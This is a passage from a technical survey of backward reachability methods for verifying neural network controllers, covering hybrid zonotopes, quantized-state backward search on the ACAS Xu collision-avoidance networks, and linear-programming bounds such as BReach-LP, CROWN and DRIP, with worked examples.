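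The representation of a hybrid zonotope grows by the same amount at every step, regardless of the number of regions, but the resulting set is hard to query. Checking whether a hybrid zonotope is empty is NP-hard, because the 3-SAT network from the previous section can also be encoded as one. In the double integrator test, the queries took 14 times as long as building the sets.

This makes speed comparisons between the two approaches misleading. An earlier version of *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* reports computing 50 backward sets for a 12-neuron pendulum model in 0.89 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for RPM, with identical results. The 0.89 seconds cover only the construction of the matrices, while RPM's 70 seconds include finding every polyhedron. The five-step set has 60 binary generators and therefore 2⁶⁰ combinations of their values,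 of which only 31 give a nonempty polytope. Plotting the set or measuring its volume still requires finding those 31.

An explicit list of polyhedra is better when an engineer has many questions about one controller, because checking a new initial set takes only one small linear program per polyhedron. For a single yes-or-no answer, the hybrid zonotope avoids work on irrelevant regions, provided the solver can handle the binary variables. The published tests of feedback loops with linear plants stop at 95 binary generators and five steps, which is too small to show how large a problem solvers can handle.

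### Exact and near-exact methods from 2026

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, extend hybrid zonotopes to loops in which recurrent ReLU networks model both plant and controller. A recurrent network carries hidden values from one step to the next, so the current state alone does not determine the next one, and repeating the one-step calculation fails. They instead construct the set of all pairs of a starting state and the state it leads to at step t. The backward set contains every starting state that is paired with a state in the target.

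The method also reduces the number of binary generators. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign over the whole operating region is linear there and needs no binary generator. The user limits how many of the remaining neurons are represented exactly. If a neuron's input ranges from −α to β, the smallest convex shape containing the two line segments of its graph is a triangle of area αβ/2. The method represents the neurons with the largest triangles exactly and replaces the rest with their triangles. This relaxation makes the result an outer approximation, unless the limit is high enough to represent every neuron exactly.

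Zhang and Xu recommend forward analysis for most safety checks because of the same count. A forward analysis encodes the network only over the initial set, where few neurons can switch. In their example of two carts joined by springs and dampers, at most nine neurons could switch up to the fifth time step. A backward analysis usually has to encode the network over the entire operating region, because the location of the predecessors isn't known in advance. They consider backward analysis mainly useful after a check has failed, to identify all the starting states that lead to the violation.

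Albool and Shoukry consider exact enumeration too expensive for large networks, so they compute an inner and an outer approximation together. Their networks replace ReLUs with polynomials in Bernstein form, whose coefficients directly bound the output. The algorithm splits the input space, or the input ranges of individual neurons, where the estimated reduction in the gap between its upper and lower bounds is largest. On some small networks with two inputs, the inner set covered at least 97% of the true set, and the true set filled at least 98% of the outer one. On image classifiers with 2.3 million parameters, the inner set covered 2% to 48%.

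The paper also applies the single-network construction to a larger system, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah with 17 state variables. It linearizes the simulator along a recorded run and merges each linear step with the controller, which gives two layers per step, or 40 layers for 20 steps. The certified sets apply only to this linearized model, and the simulator can behave differently when the robot's feet make or break contact with the ground.

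## Backward analysis on a grid of states: the aircraft collision-avoidance case

Bak and Tran analysed ACAS Xu by stepping the aircraft backward in time under each of the five possible commands. They found near-collisions that happen even when the sensors are perfect and the aircraft follows every advisory immediately.

### The collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu steers one aircraft, the ownship, away from another, the intruder. Its designers calculated scores for every advisory in advance and stored them in a large lookup table. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that such a table strains the memory of current avionics and that neural networks can approximate it in about a thousandth of the space.

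The compressed version has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network reads the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its relative heading and the two speeds. It outputs five scores, and the lowest one determines the advisory for the next second:

- clear of conflict, which the study treats as flying straight
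- a weak turn to the left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second
- a strong turn to the left or right, at 3 degrees per second.

The unsafe set consists of near mid-air collision states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when τ is zero. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, which is outside the networks' operating range.

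Most verification research on these networks concerns single decisions, like the head-on test that Vincent and Schwager ran. The benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still include ten properties of this kind. A network could satisfy all ten and still steer an aircraft into a collision during a minute of flight, because the properties don't account for how the aircraft move.

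### Why a short list of commands helps

Under a fixed advisory, the ownship turns at a constant rate c. Its position (x, y) and velocity (vₓ, v_y) then follow linear equations:

ẋ = vₓ, ẏ = v_y, v̇ₓ = −c·v_y, v̇_y = c·vₓ

The intruder flies straight, so its equations are linear too. If s is the vector of all eight coordinates, one second of flight takes s to e^(A_c)·s, where the matrix A_c depends only on the turn rate. The inverse e^(−A_c) always exists, and it maps a polytope of states to the polytope of states one second earlier.

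The input held during that second is unknown, but with only five possibilities the analyst can try them all. If fₐ is the one-second map under advisory a, then

P₁(T) = ⋃ₐ { s : fₐ(s) ∈ T and π(s) = a }

The first condition is easy to solve. The second still involves the network, and the boundary between two advisories can have a complicated shape.

### The quantized-state method

Bak and Tran deal with that boundary by rounding the state before it enters the network. Their grid divides the two coordinates of relative position, the ownship's heading and the two speeds into cells. Every state in a cell receives the same advisory, so the network only has to run once per cell. The aircraft still move from their exact positions.

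The search for a collision then works as follows:

1. Divide the unsafe set into cells. To avoid duplicates, place the intruder at the origin flying east. Combine each cell with each advisory that could have been in force during the last second, and with two vertical cases: either τ is zero throughout, or it has been counting down.
2. Apply e^(−A_c) for that advisory to get the polytope of states one second earlier.
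3. Find the grid cells that overlap this polytope, using small linear programs.
4. Run the network on each of these cells and keep those for which it issues the advisory assumed in step 2. The choice of network depends on the advisory before that, so repeat this for all five possibilities.
5. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart throughout a kept cell, stop. The rounded system has a path from a real initial state to a collision.
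6. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the part of the polytope that lies in the kept cells. If the network issued the right advisory in every cell, the polytope stays whole. If not, cut it along the cell boundaries and continue with each kept piece.

If every branch of the search runs out of predecessors, the rounded system is safe for encounters of any length. A branch could in theory continue forever without reaching an initial state, but Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

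Step 6 keeps only the part of each cell inside the polytope. If the search carried whole cells backward instead, it would add extra states at every step, and these would accumulate over a hundred steps.

### The collisions it found

The first attempt covered all speeds in the networks' operating range, with cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Four squares cover the 500-foot circle around the intruder. Combining these with 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 headings, five advisories and two vertical cases gives 1,267,200 starting cells. On a server with 128 virtual processors, the search usually found a collision within a minute.

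Bak and Tran then replayed these encounters on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. They present four such cases:

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Duration | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 58 seconds | The ownship turns as soon as the intruder is in range, but too slowly to escape |
| 114 | 1,100 | 61 seconds | The ownship is already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into that path |
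| 964 | 1,198 | 75 seconds | The system keeps commanding a right turn in the final seconds |
| 111 | 390 | 159 seconds | The advisory switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

The second case is the most worrying, because the aircraft would have missed each other without the system. The third is a narrow violation, with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart when τ reaches zero. In the fourth, the switch happens just as the bearing to the intruder wraps from −180 to 180 degrees. The network's input jumps although the aircraft have barely moved, and Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

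Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran next restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Using position and speed cells half as wide, they searched 3.7 million starting cells in about 32 minutes and proved the rounded system safe. The third case in the table comes from the speed range just below, 950 to 1,000 feet per second.

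Random simulation finds some of these failures but misses the extreme ones. About 1,700 of 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude ended in collision, none with an ownship faster than 452 feet per second. The backward search found a collision with an ownship flying at 882 feet per second. Another 150 million simulations with τ counting down produced only about seven collisions.

These results concern networks that compress the lookup table from an early prototype of ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran did not run the same encounters with the table itself, so their study doesn't show whether the compression caused the collisions or the table would also have led to them.

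### What a proof covers

The safety proof applies to the system with rounding, and the original system can behave differently. Suppose the plant x⁺ = x + u from the running example has a controller with only two commands, +1 for x ≥ 0.3 and −0.5 otherwise. The unsafe set is again [1, 2]. Its predecessors under +1 are [0, 1], and within that interval the controller issues +1 only on [0.3, 1]. Its predecessors under −0.5 are [1.5, 2.5], but the controller never issues −0.5 there, so that command contributes nothing.

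If we round x to the midpoint of a cell of width 0.5, all states from 0 up to 0.5 count as 0.25 and receive −0.5, so the search keeps only [0.5, 1]. The state 0.4 is safe in the rounded system, but the original controller sends it to 1.4. With cells of width 0.25, the state 0.4 counts as 0.375 and the search includes it. The search now also includes 0.28, which the original controller moves away from the unsafe set. Replaying both states on the original controller shows that only 0.4 is dangerous.

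Bak and Tran use the same combination of refinement and replay. They prove that repeatedly halving the cells eventually yields either a collision in the original system or a proof that some rounded version is safe. They acknowledge that such a proof doesn't show that the original system is safe.

Rober and colleagues object that the added rounding can change the controller's overall behaviour. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, similarly describe the rounded system as a surrogate. The objection matters for the safety proof at high ownship speeds but doesn't weaken the collision findings, which Bak and Tran confirmed on the original networks.

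Building the rounding into the deployed system solves this problem, because the aircraft then flies with the same controller that the analyst verified. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) proposed this for checks of single decisions. Its method rounds inputs to the grid points of the lookup table, which is equivalent to looking up the nearest entry. In earlier simulations, this lookup had avoided collisions effectively. The extra layer added about 2% to the running time, and checking all 860,672 grid points took less than a second, even for a network with seven hidden layers of 100 neurons. Because the check only involves running the network, it can use the same software as the aircraft, which rules out errors from differences in floating-point arithmetic.

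This answer is sound, but the evidence on performance does not directly apply to Bak and Tran's method, because their grid differs from the table's. They expect rounding to reduce performance only slightly, but report no measurement of the loss. An engineer would have to test the rounded controller, for instance for unnecessary alerts, before deploying it.

The proof also has a gap, since it checks for collisions only once per second. Two fast aircraft flying toward each other can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran suggest closing this gap with standard techniques that enlarge the sets to cover the motion between checks.

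### Later work on collision avoidance

Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, turned the problem into eight benchmarks. The easiest varies only the intruder's initial position, and the hardest varies position, heading and both speeds. Sheikhi and Bak considered the hardest one too difficult for the verification tools of the time. Earlier closed-loop studies had allowed only a few hundred feet of uncertainty around particular encounters.

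Bak and Tran's proof excludes intruders that turn. In random encounters at equal altitude, about 8 in a million ended in a collision when the intruder flew straight, compared with between 411 and 599 in a million when it turned at a constant rate, depending on the turn. A proof for straight-flying intruders is therefore weak evidence about the risk from one that manoeuvres.

Teuber and colleagues avoid both rounding and a time limit by starting from a set of manoeuvres that earlier researchers had proved safe for all time, and checking that every decision of the network stays within it. They applied this to a related set of networks that issue climb and descent advisories, with an intruder in level flight. The networks were safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", and unsafe after each of the other six alerts tested. In one encounter, the network reversed a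 climb into a descent and caused a near-collision six seconds later. The analysis took 0.3 to 5.5 hours per previous advisory. The approach requires a suitable set of manoeuvres that has already been proved safe, and producing that proof for a new plant is a substantial task.

### The cost of a grid

Halving the cell width in all five coordinates multiplies the number of cells by 2⁵ = 32. Each additional state variable multiplies the number of cells again, so Sheikhi and Bak doubt that rounding suits controllers with more inputs. The same growth limits methods that store a value at every grid point, such as classical Hamilton-Jacobi analysis.

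Working backward takes less computation because the search starts from a small region. Covering the networks' full range takes about 46,000 squares with 500-foot sides, while covering the unsafe circle takes only four. The search goes on to visit many other cells, but only those that could lead to a collision.

Julian and Kochenderfer had used a forward method on a simplified version of ACAS Xu with fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. Bounding the networks' outputs on 74 million cells took 227 processor-hours. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 61 seconds on 128 virtual processors. That is at most about two processor-hours, roughly a hundredth as much. However, Julian and Kochenderfer's result holds without rounding, because they allowed for every advisory that the network could issue anywhere in a cell.

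Cells of different sizes can also save time. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) splits cells only where the network might issue more than one advisory. This took 656 seconds for the climb-and-descent networks, compared with an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid. In the worst case, the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

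A controller with a continuous output, such as a steering angle, has infinitely many possible commands, so the analyst cannot step backward under each one. Rounding the state would make the number of commands finite, but there could be as many commands as grid cells, so the analyst would lose the advantage of a short list.

One alternative is to bound the controller's output over each cell, as ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) did in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* for an aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a taxiway. They fitted a linear model to the controller around each cell, bounded the model's error and computed which cells the aircraft could reach in one time step. They then searched backward through these transitions from the unsafe cells to find every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway. This method handles continuous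 outputs, but it tracks whole cells from step to step, so the approximation error accumulates. Methods based on linear programs also bound the controller's output, but they don't need a grid of the whole state space.

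## Outer bounds from linear programs

Rober, Everett and How enclose the backprojection set in a box without listing the controller's linear regions or dividing the whole state space into cells. Their method needs a linear plant, x⁺ = Ax + Bu + c, where c is a known constant vector. The controller can use ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations, because the method replaces the network with two linear functions that bound its output from below and above. Given these bounds, a linear program can find how far the dangerous states extend in each direction.

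Such bounds hold only over a limited region, the relaxation domain, for which the method uses a box around the backreachable set.

### The three steps

Suppose that T, U and X are convex polytopes and that the state has n coordinates. To go one step back:

1. Ignore the network. For each coordinate xₖ, find the smallest and largest value it can take subject to

   Ax + Bu + c ∈ T, u ∈ U, x ∈ X

   These 2n linear programs give a box R̄₁ that contains the backreachable set.

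2. Compute linear bounds on the network over this box with an algorithm called CROWN. It returns matrices Φ and Ψ and vectors β and α such that

   Φx + β ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + α for every x in R̄₁

3. Find the smallest and largest value of each coordinate again, now subject to

   Ax + Bu + c ∈ T, Φx + β ≤ u ≤ Ψx + α, x ∈ R̄₁

   These 2n programs give a second box, P̄₁, which is the outer approximation of P₁(T).

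Both x and u are unknowns in these programs. Step 3 accepts any control input between the two bounds rather than requiring u = π(x), which would not be a linear constraint. The plant must also be linear, since otherwise the condition that the next state lies in T would not be linear. According to Akinwande and colleagues, most backward methods for neural feedback loops still assume linear plants.

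Everett and colleagues had already used the programs of step 1 for their inner approximations, but kept only the states from which *every* input between the bounds leads into the target. An outer approximation needs the states from which *at least one* such input does. Everett and colleagues' closed-form formula does not cover this case, so Rober, Everett and How solve linear programs instead.

They also considered cutting the backreachable box into cells, running a forward analysis from each cell and discarding the cells that cannot reach the target. They decided against it because the cells might have to line up exactly with the boundary where the controller switches from one route to another, which is hard to find. A linear program can remove part of a cell, whereas a forward analysis keeps or discards all of it.

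### How CROWN bounds a network

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer. CROWN bounds each neuron with two straight lines, then combines the lines.

Take a single ReLU whose input z lies between l and h. If l ≥ 0, the output is simply z, and if h ≤ 0, it is zero. In both cases the function is linear and the bounds are exact. If l is negative and h positive, the graph bends at zero. The function is convex, so the line through its two endpoints, (l, 0) and (h, h), lies above it:

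ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

Any line sz with a slope s between 0 and 1 lies below it. The gap between such a line and the ReLU consists of two triangles, one on each side of zero, with a total area of

s·l²/2 + (1 − s)·h²/2

This expression is linear in s, so it is smallest at s = 0 or s = 1. CROWN uses s = 1 if h ≥ |l| and s = 0 otherwise. Fast-Lin, an earlier algorithm, gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one. On large ReLU networks, the adaptive choice improved the certified bounds by 19% to 26%.

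To bound a whole network, CROWN starts from the output, which is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. For an upper bound, it replaces each ReLU with its upper line if the weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the substitution layer by layer until the bound depends only on the network's input. The lower bound uses the opposite lines.

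For example, the controller π(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Over the interval [−1, 2], CROWN bounds it by

(2x − 1)/3 ≤ π(x) ≤ (2x + 2)/3

At x = 2 the output is 1, but the upper bound is 2. The second ReLU equals 1 there, which lowers the output, but its lower line is zero, so it doesn't lower the bound. Gaps like this can add up in a network with many neurons.

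CROWN also needs the range [l, h] of every hidden neuron, which it finds by applying the same procedure to the earlier layers. For a network with m layers of w neurons each, the total work is on the order of m²w³. Zhang, Weng and colleagues bounded networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, so bounding the small controllers in this literature takes very little time.

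### The running example with relaxed bounds

For the running example, x⁺ = x + u with π(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5 and target [1, 2], step 1 gives the backreachable set found earlier, R̄₁ = [−1.5, 2.5].

For step 2, l = −1.5 and h = 2.5. The upper line is 2.5(x + 1.5)/4, and the lower line has slope 1 because 2.5 is larger than 1.5:

x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.625x + 0.9375

Subtracting 0.5 gives the bounds on the control input:

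x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ 0.625x + 0.4375

In step 3, adding x to these bounds shows that the next state can be anything from 2x − 0.5 to 1.625x + 0.4375. This range has to overlap [1, 2]:

- 2x − 0.5 ≤ 2 gives x ≤ 1.25
- 1.625x + 0.4375 ≥ 1 gives x ≥ 0.346.

The outer approximation is therefore P̄₁ = [0.346, 1.25], while the exact set is [0.75, 1.25].

The right end is exact because the lower line coincides with the ReLU for positive x. The error at the left end comes from the upper line. At x = 0.346 the controller applies about −0.154 and moves the state to 0.192, but the upper bound allows an input of 0.654, which would move the state to 1.

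The right end depends heavily on the choice of lower line. Fast-Lin's slope of 0.625 would put it at 1.54, and a slope of zero would put it at 2.5, the edge of the backreachable set.

### Why the box contains every dangerous state

Take any state x in the operating region that the controller really does drive into T. If the network respects the control limits, x lies in the backreachable set and therefore in R̄₁. CROWN's bounds hold everywhere in R̄₁, so π(x) lies between them, and the pair (x, π(x)) satisfies the constraints of step 3. Each coordinate of x must then lie between the minimum and the maximum that step 3 found, which places x in P̄₁. In short:

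P₁(T) ⊆ { x ∈ R̄₁ : some u between the bounds gives Ax + Bu + c ∈ T } ⊆ P̄₁

The first inclusion loses precision because linear bounds replace the network, and the second because a box replaces a polytope.

This argument fails if the network can exceed the stated control limits. Suppose an analyst wrongly sets the upper limit in the running example to 0 instead of 2.5. Step 1 then gives [1, 2.5], and the final box omits the states from 0.75 to 1, even though the controller drives them into the unsafe set. An engineer can prevent this by clipping the network's output, or by using CROWN's bounds on the output over the whole operating region as the limits.

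An outer approximation can also cause a false alarm. A system that starts in I = [−1, 0.4] never reaches [1, 2], but I overlaps P̄₁ between 0.346 and 0.4, so these bounds don't prove it safe.

### Going back several steps

The simplest extension, which Rober, Everett and How call BReach-LP, treats P̄₁ as the new target and repeats the three steps to get P̄₂, and so on. Rober, Katz and colleagues call this approach concrete. After every step, a concrete analysis keeps only a simple shape in place of the set, so any state that can reach this shape counts as dangerous. A symbolic analysis keeps the constraints of several steps in one optimization problem. To find P̄₂, it requires that one input take x₂ to some x₁ in P̄₁ and that a further input take x₁ into the original target T.

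The difference matters even without a neural network. Suppose a plant rotates a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees at each step, the control input is fixed at zero, and the target is an upright square centered at the origin. One step back, the exact set is the same square rotated by 45 degrees, and the smallest upright box around it has twice the target's area. Two steps back, the exact set is the original square again, because two rotations make a quarter turn. A symbolic analysis finds this square, but an analysis that continues from the box gets a new box with four times the target's area. Rober, Everett and How call this accumulation of error the wrapping effect, which is its standard name.

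They reduce it with ReBReach-LP, which first runs BReach-LP and then makes a second pass over all steps except the first. For step t, the second pass changes the calculation in two ways:

- CROWN bounds the network over the box P̄ₜ from the first pass, which is usually much smaller than the backreachable box.
- The linear programs require the state to pass through all the later boxes and end in the target, with every control input between bounds that CROWN computed over the corresponding box.

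HyBReach-LP, which Rober, Katz and colleagues added later, makes only one pass. It includes the constraints of all later steps from the start, but it relaxes the current step over the backreachable box because P̄ₜ has not been computed yet.

The running example shows what each change contributes. All three algorithms start with P̄₁ = [0.346, 1.25]. For the second step, the backreachable box is [−2.154, 1.75]. The negative side is now longer, so CROWN uses a lower line of slope zero:

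0 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.448x + 0.966

BReach-LP asks which states can reach [0.346, 1.25] under these bounds and obtains [−0.082, 1.75].

HyBReach-LP uses the same bounds for the second step but also requires the state to reach [1, 2] on the following step. Every state in P̄₁ is positive, so CROWN's bounds are exact there. Only the states from 0.75 to 1.25 satisfy the added requirement. A state that moves to 0.4 no longer counts as dangerous, because the controller would then move it to 0.3. The added requirement raises the lower end of the box from −0.082 to 0.196.

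ReBReach-LP also relaxes the second step again, over [−0.082, 1.75]. Nearly all of this interval is positive, so the new lines lie close to the ReLU:

x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.955x + 0.079

| Algorithm | Region over which it relaxes the second step | Set two steps back | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | [−2.154, 1.75] | [−0.082, 1.75] | 1.83 |
| HyBReach-LP | [−2.154, 1.75] | [0.196, 1.75] | 1.55 |
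| ReBReach-LP | [−0.082, 1.75] | [0.599, 0.875] | 0.28 |
| Exact | none | [0.625, 0.875] | 0.25 |

In one dimension, keeping the later constraints helps only because CROWN recomputes its bounds over the smaller interval P̄₁. With the original bounds, every state in P̄₁ could still reach the target, so the extra constraints would exclude none of them. In higher dimensions, the extra constraints can also exclude parts of the box that step 3 included only to make the set rectangular.

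The same soundness argument applies to all three algorithms. If the controller takes a state into T in t steps, the trajectory passes through every later box and its inputs lie between the bounds at each step. The trajectory therefore satisfies all the constraints, so the box must contain its starting state. Rober (2023) proves soundness for four variants in *BReach-LP*, a master's-level account of the framework.

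The symbolic programs are larger than the BReach-LP programs. For a plant with two state variables and one control input, a BReach-LP program has three unknowns, while a symbolic program five steps back has fifteen. Linear programs of this size are still easy to solve, so Rober, Katz and colleagues keep the constraints of all steps when the plant is linear.

For a system with n state variables, BReach-LP solves 2nrt linear programs in step 3 if it goes back t steps and divides each relaxation domain into r pieces. ReBReach-LP solves 2nr(2t − 1), nearly twice as many. For a fixed r, both numbers grow linearly with n, but r can grow very quickly with n. For instance, splitting each of six coordinates into five parts gives 15,625 pieces.

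### The double-integrator experiment

Rober, Katz and colleagues compared the three algorithms on a double integrator with a time step of one second. The position p and velocity v follow

p⁺ = p + v + 0.5u, v⁺ = v + u

The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons each. Its training data came from a model predictive controller, which computes each control input by solving an optimization problem over the next few steps.

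Their error measure compares the area of the computed box with the area of the smallest box around the true backprojection set:

error = (A_computed − A_true)/A_true

An error of 0 means that the computed box is as small as possible, and an error of 1 means that it has twice the necessary area. The true box was estimated by simulation. Because sampling can miss the outermost states, this estimate may be slightly too small and the error slightly too large.

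The table gives the error at the last of five backward steps and the run times before and after two improvements to the software.

| Algorithm | Final error | Original run time (s) | Improved run time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BReach-LP | 24.5 | 1.540 | 0.855 |
| HyBReach-LP | 4.68 | 2.243 | 0.838 |
| ReBReach-LP | 2.97 | 3.410 | 1.425 |

BReach-LP's final box is 25.5 times as large as necessary, compared with 5.7 times for HyBReach-LP and 4.0 times for ReBReach-LP. In the original 2022 comparison, Rober, Everett and How found similar errors of 21.96 for BReach-LP and 2.74 for ReBReach-LP.

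The first software improvement, disciplined parametric programming, lets the modelling software solve many similar linear programs more efficiently. The second, SkipLP, leaves out programs that cannot affect the result. When the relaxation domain has several pieces, one box must enclose the dangerous states from all of them. If a piece doesn't extend beyond the current box in some direction, SkipLP skips the linear program for that piece and direction.

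With these changes, HyBReach-LP takes no longer than BReach-LP and its error is less than a fifth as large, so there is little reason to use BReach-LP on a problem like this. Rober, Katz and colleagues recommend HyBReach-LP as the default, although ReBReach-LP remains the most accurate of the three. ReBReach-LP takes another 0.6 seconds but produces a box that is 30% smaller, which may well be worth the extra time when a safety proof narrowly fails with HyBReach-LP.

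These results all cover only five steps. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) tested ReBReach-LP ten steps back on a double integrator and reported an approximation ratio of 4,021 after 43 seconds, so keeping the constraints of later steps evidently does not stop the error from growing. The paper's own method, INVPROP, achieved a ratio of 1.46 in 18 seconds.

### Why the error stays above zero

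The first source of looseness is the gap between CROWN's bounds and the network. This gap tends to be large when the relaxation domain is large, and *DRIP* (Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei, 2022) identifies the size of the backreachable set as a major cause of loose results. Dividing the domain or repeatedly shrinking it narrows the gap, as the next section explains.

The boxes are the second source of conservatism, because a backprojection set can be long, thin and diagonal, and an upright box around it then consists mostly of safe states. Albool and Shoukry also note that keeping a single box per time step can make the method conservative. The error measure above doesn't count this loss at the final step, because it compares the computed box with the best possible box rather than the set itself.

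HyBReach-LP's error on the double integrator did not fall to zero even when Rober, Katz and colleagues divided the relaxation domain into 100 × 100 pieces. They traced the remaining error to states that can reach the target by passing through the computed boxes but not through the true backprojection sets. The linear programs can only constrain a trajectory to stay in the boxes because the true sets are unknown.

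Finer pieces don't remove these trajectories, because they improve the bounds only at the step being computed. For each later step, HyBReach-LP uses one pair of linear bounds over the entire box. If the controller is nonlinear inside that box, there is a gap between the bounds, and a state in a corner outside the true set may appear able to reach the target through an input that the network would never apply there. Earlier states that lead to this corner then count as dangerous too. Rober, Katz and colleagues conclude that the method needs shapes that fit the true sets more closely than axis-aligned boxes.

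## Tightening the bounds by shrinking the region of relaxation

Ideally, the analyst would relax the controller over only the backprojection set, since no other state matters, but that is the set they are trying to find. The methods in the previous section instead start from the backreachable box, which is often so large that CROWN's bounds are loose.

### Reusing each outer set as the next region

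The first pass produces an outer approximation that contains every state the controller drives into the target, so the bounds on the network then only need to hold inside it. DRIP (Domain Refinement Iteration with Polytopes) runs CROWN again over this smaller region, gets a tighter set and repeats.

In the running example, the first pass relaxes the network over [−1.5, 2.5] and returns [0.346, 1.25]. Every state in that interval is positive, so on the second pass the ReLU is always active and CROWN's bounds are exact. The condition 1 ≤ 2x − 0.5 ≤ 2 then gives [0.75, 1.25], the exact backprojection set.

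Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei prove that the result is valid after any number of passes. Let the target be T = {y : Hy ≤ h}, and let D be any region that contains P₁(T). Applied to the closed-loop map over D, CROWN finds a matrix Q and a vector q such that

Qx + q ≤ H F(x) for every x in D

The next region is

D′ = { x ∈ D : Qx + q ≤ h }

Take any state x in P₁(T). It lies in D, so the bound holds at x, and H F(x) ≤ h because F(x) is in the target. Together these give Qx + q ≤ h, so x is in D′. Hence P₁(T) ⊆ D′ ⊆ D, and D′ can replace D on the next pass. The backreachable box is a valid first region as long as the network's outputs stay within the control limits. The final region becomes the target for the next step back. Since it contains P₁(T), its predecessors include all of P₂(T).

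D′ keeps all the inequalities of D because CROWN's new linear bounds are not always tighter. For instance, CROWN bounds ReLU(x) from below by x over [−1.5, 2.5] but by zero over the smaller interval [−1.5, 1], which is a worse bound for positive x.

### Facets from the target, bounds from the vertices

The calculation above needs no linear programs after the one that finds the first box. Each row of H describes one facet of the target, and CROWN turns it into one facet of the new region, so the analyst doesn't have to choose directions in which to bound the set. The result is a polytope instead of a box.

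For the rotating plant from the previous section, a box around the backward set doubled in area at every step. DRIP's facets turn with the set, so DRIP recovers the exact square at every step.

A polytope is useful as the next region only if CROWN can work with it. Earlier methods first enclosed the polytope in a box, which can undo much of the tightening. Suppose a neuron's input is x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 and the region is the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The input is 0.5 along the whole segment, so the neuron is always on. Over the smallest box containing the segment, the input ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so CROWN has to relax the neuron.

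DRIP avoids the box by writing each point of the polytope as a weighted average of its vertices, x = Vs, where the columns of V are the vertices and the weights s are nonnegative and add up to 1. Multiplication by V becomes an extra linear layer in front of the network. A linear function of s reaches its minimum when all the weight is on one vertex, so finding that minimum only requires comparing the coefficients.

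### What DRIP achieved

Everett and colleagues added these parts one at a time on the double integrator, working back five steps. With boxes and linear programs, refinement stopped helping after five iterations. Taking facets from the target made the first three sets nearly perfect after five iterations but left some slack in the last two. Relaxing over the vertices tightened those too. The error at the final step was 371 times smaller than with BReach-LP, and the run time was similar, at about 0.3 seconds.

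BReach-LP is a weak baseline, since HyBReach-LP had already cut its error by a factor of five on a similar test. The error measure also favours polytopes because it uses the area of the true set rather than the area of the smallest box around it, so even the best possible box has an error above zero. But neither point comes close to explaining the factor of 371.

The second test was a ground robot that steers around an obstacle, T. After splitting T into four cells and refining each one 15 times, DRIP returned a one-step set, P₁(T), that lay entirely inside T. The predecessors of P₁(T) are then contained in those of T, so P₂(T) also lies in T, and so on for every further step. The robot can therefore be in the obstacle at any later time only if it starts there. Earlier methods had used 16 cells for the same robot.

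### The growing number of facets

In n dimensions, the first region is a box with 2n facets. If the target is also a box, each iteration adds up to 2n more. At the next step back, the target is the polytope just computed, so each iteration can add as many facets as that polytope has. With two state variables and five iterations per step, the maximum numbers of facets after one to five steps are 24, 124, 624, 3,124 and 15,624. In general, the number of facets after t steps with k iterations each can reach the order of kᵗn.

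The number of vertices can grow even faster. In two dimensions a polygon has as many vertices as sides, but in six dimensions the number of vertices can grow with the cube of the number of facets. A variant called DRIP-HPoly keeps the facets from the target but relaxes the network over a box, so it never computes vertices. Everett and colleagues also suggest replacing each polytope with a simpler outer bound, although they didn't need to for the systems they tested. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* left DRIP out of a comparison over a longer horizon of ten steps because the implementation became numerically unstable.

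An extension called DRIPY carries the refinement loop over to nonlinear plants.

### When refinement stalls

Refinement helps only if the first pass removes part of the initial region. If that region is so large that the relaxed controller could reach the target from every state in it, the second pass starts from the same region and gives the same result.

This can happen with a single neuron. Take the plant x⁺ = x + u with the controller u = 3 ReLU(−x), the operating region [−0.8, 2] and the unsafe set [0, 1]. Negative states move to −2x and the others stay where they are, so the exact backprojection set is [−0.5, 1]. The backreachable set is [−0.8, 1]. Over that interval CROWN computes

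0 ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ 4(1 − x)/9

and the next state can be anything from x to (4 − x)/3. For every x between −0.8 and 1, this range overlaps the unsafe set. The first pass removes nothing, and neither will the hundredth.
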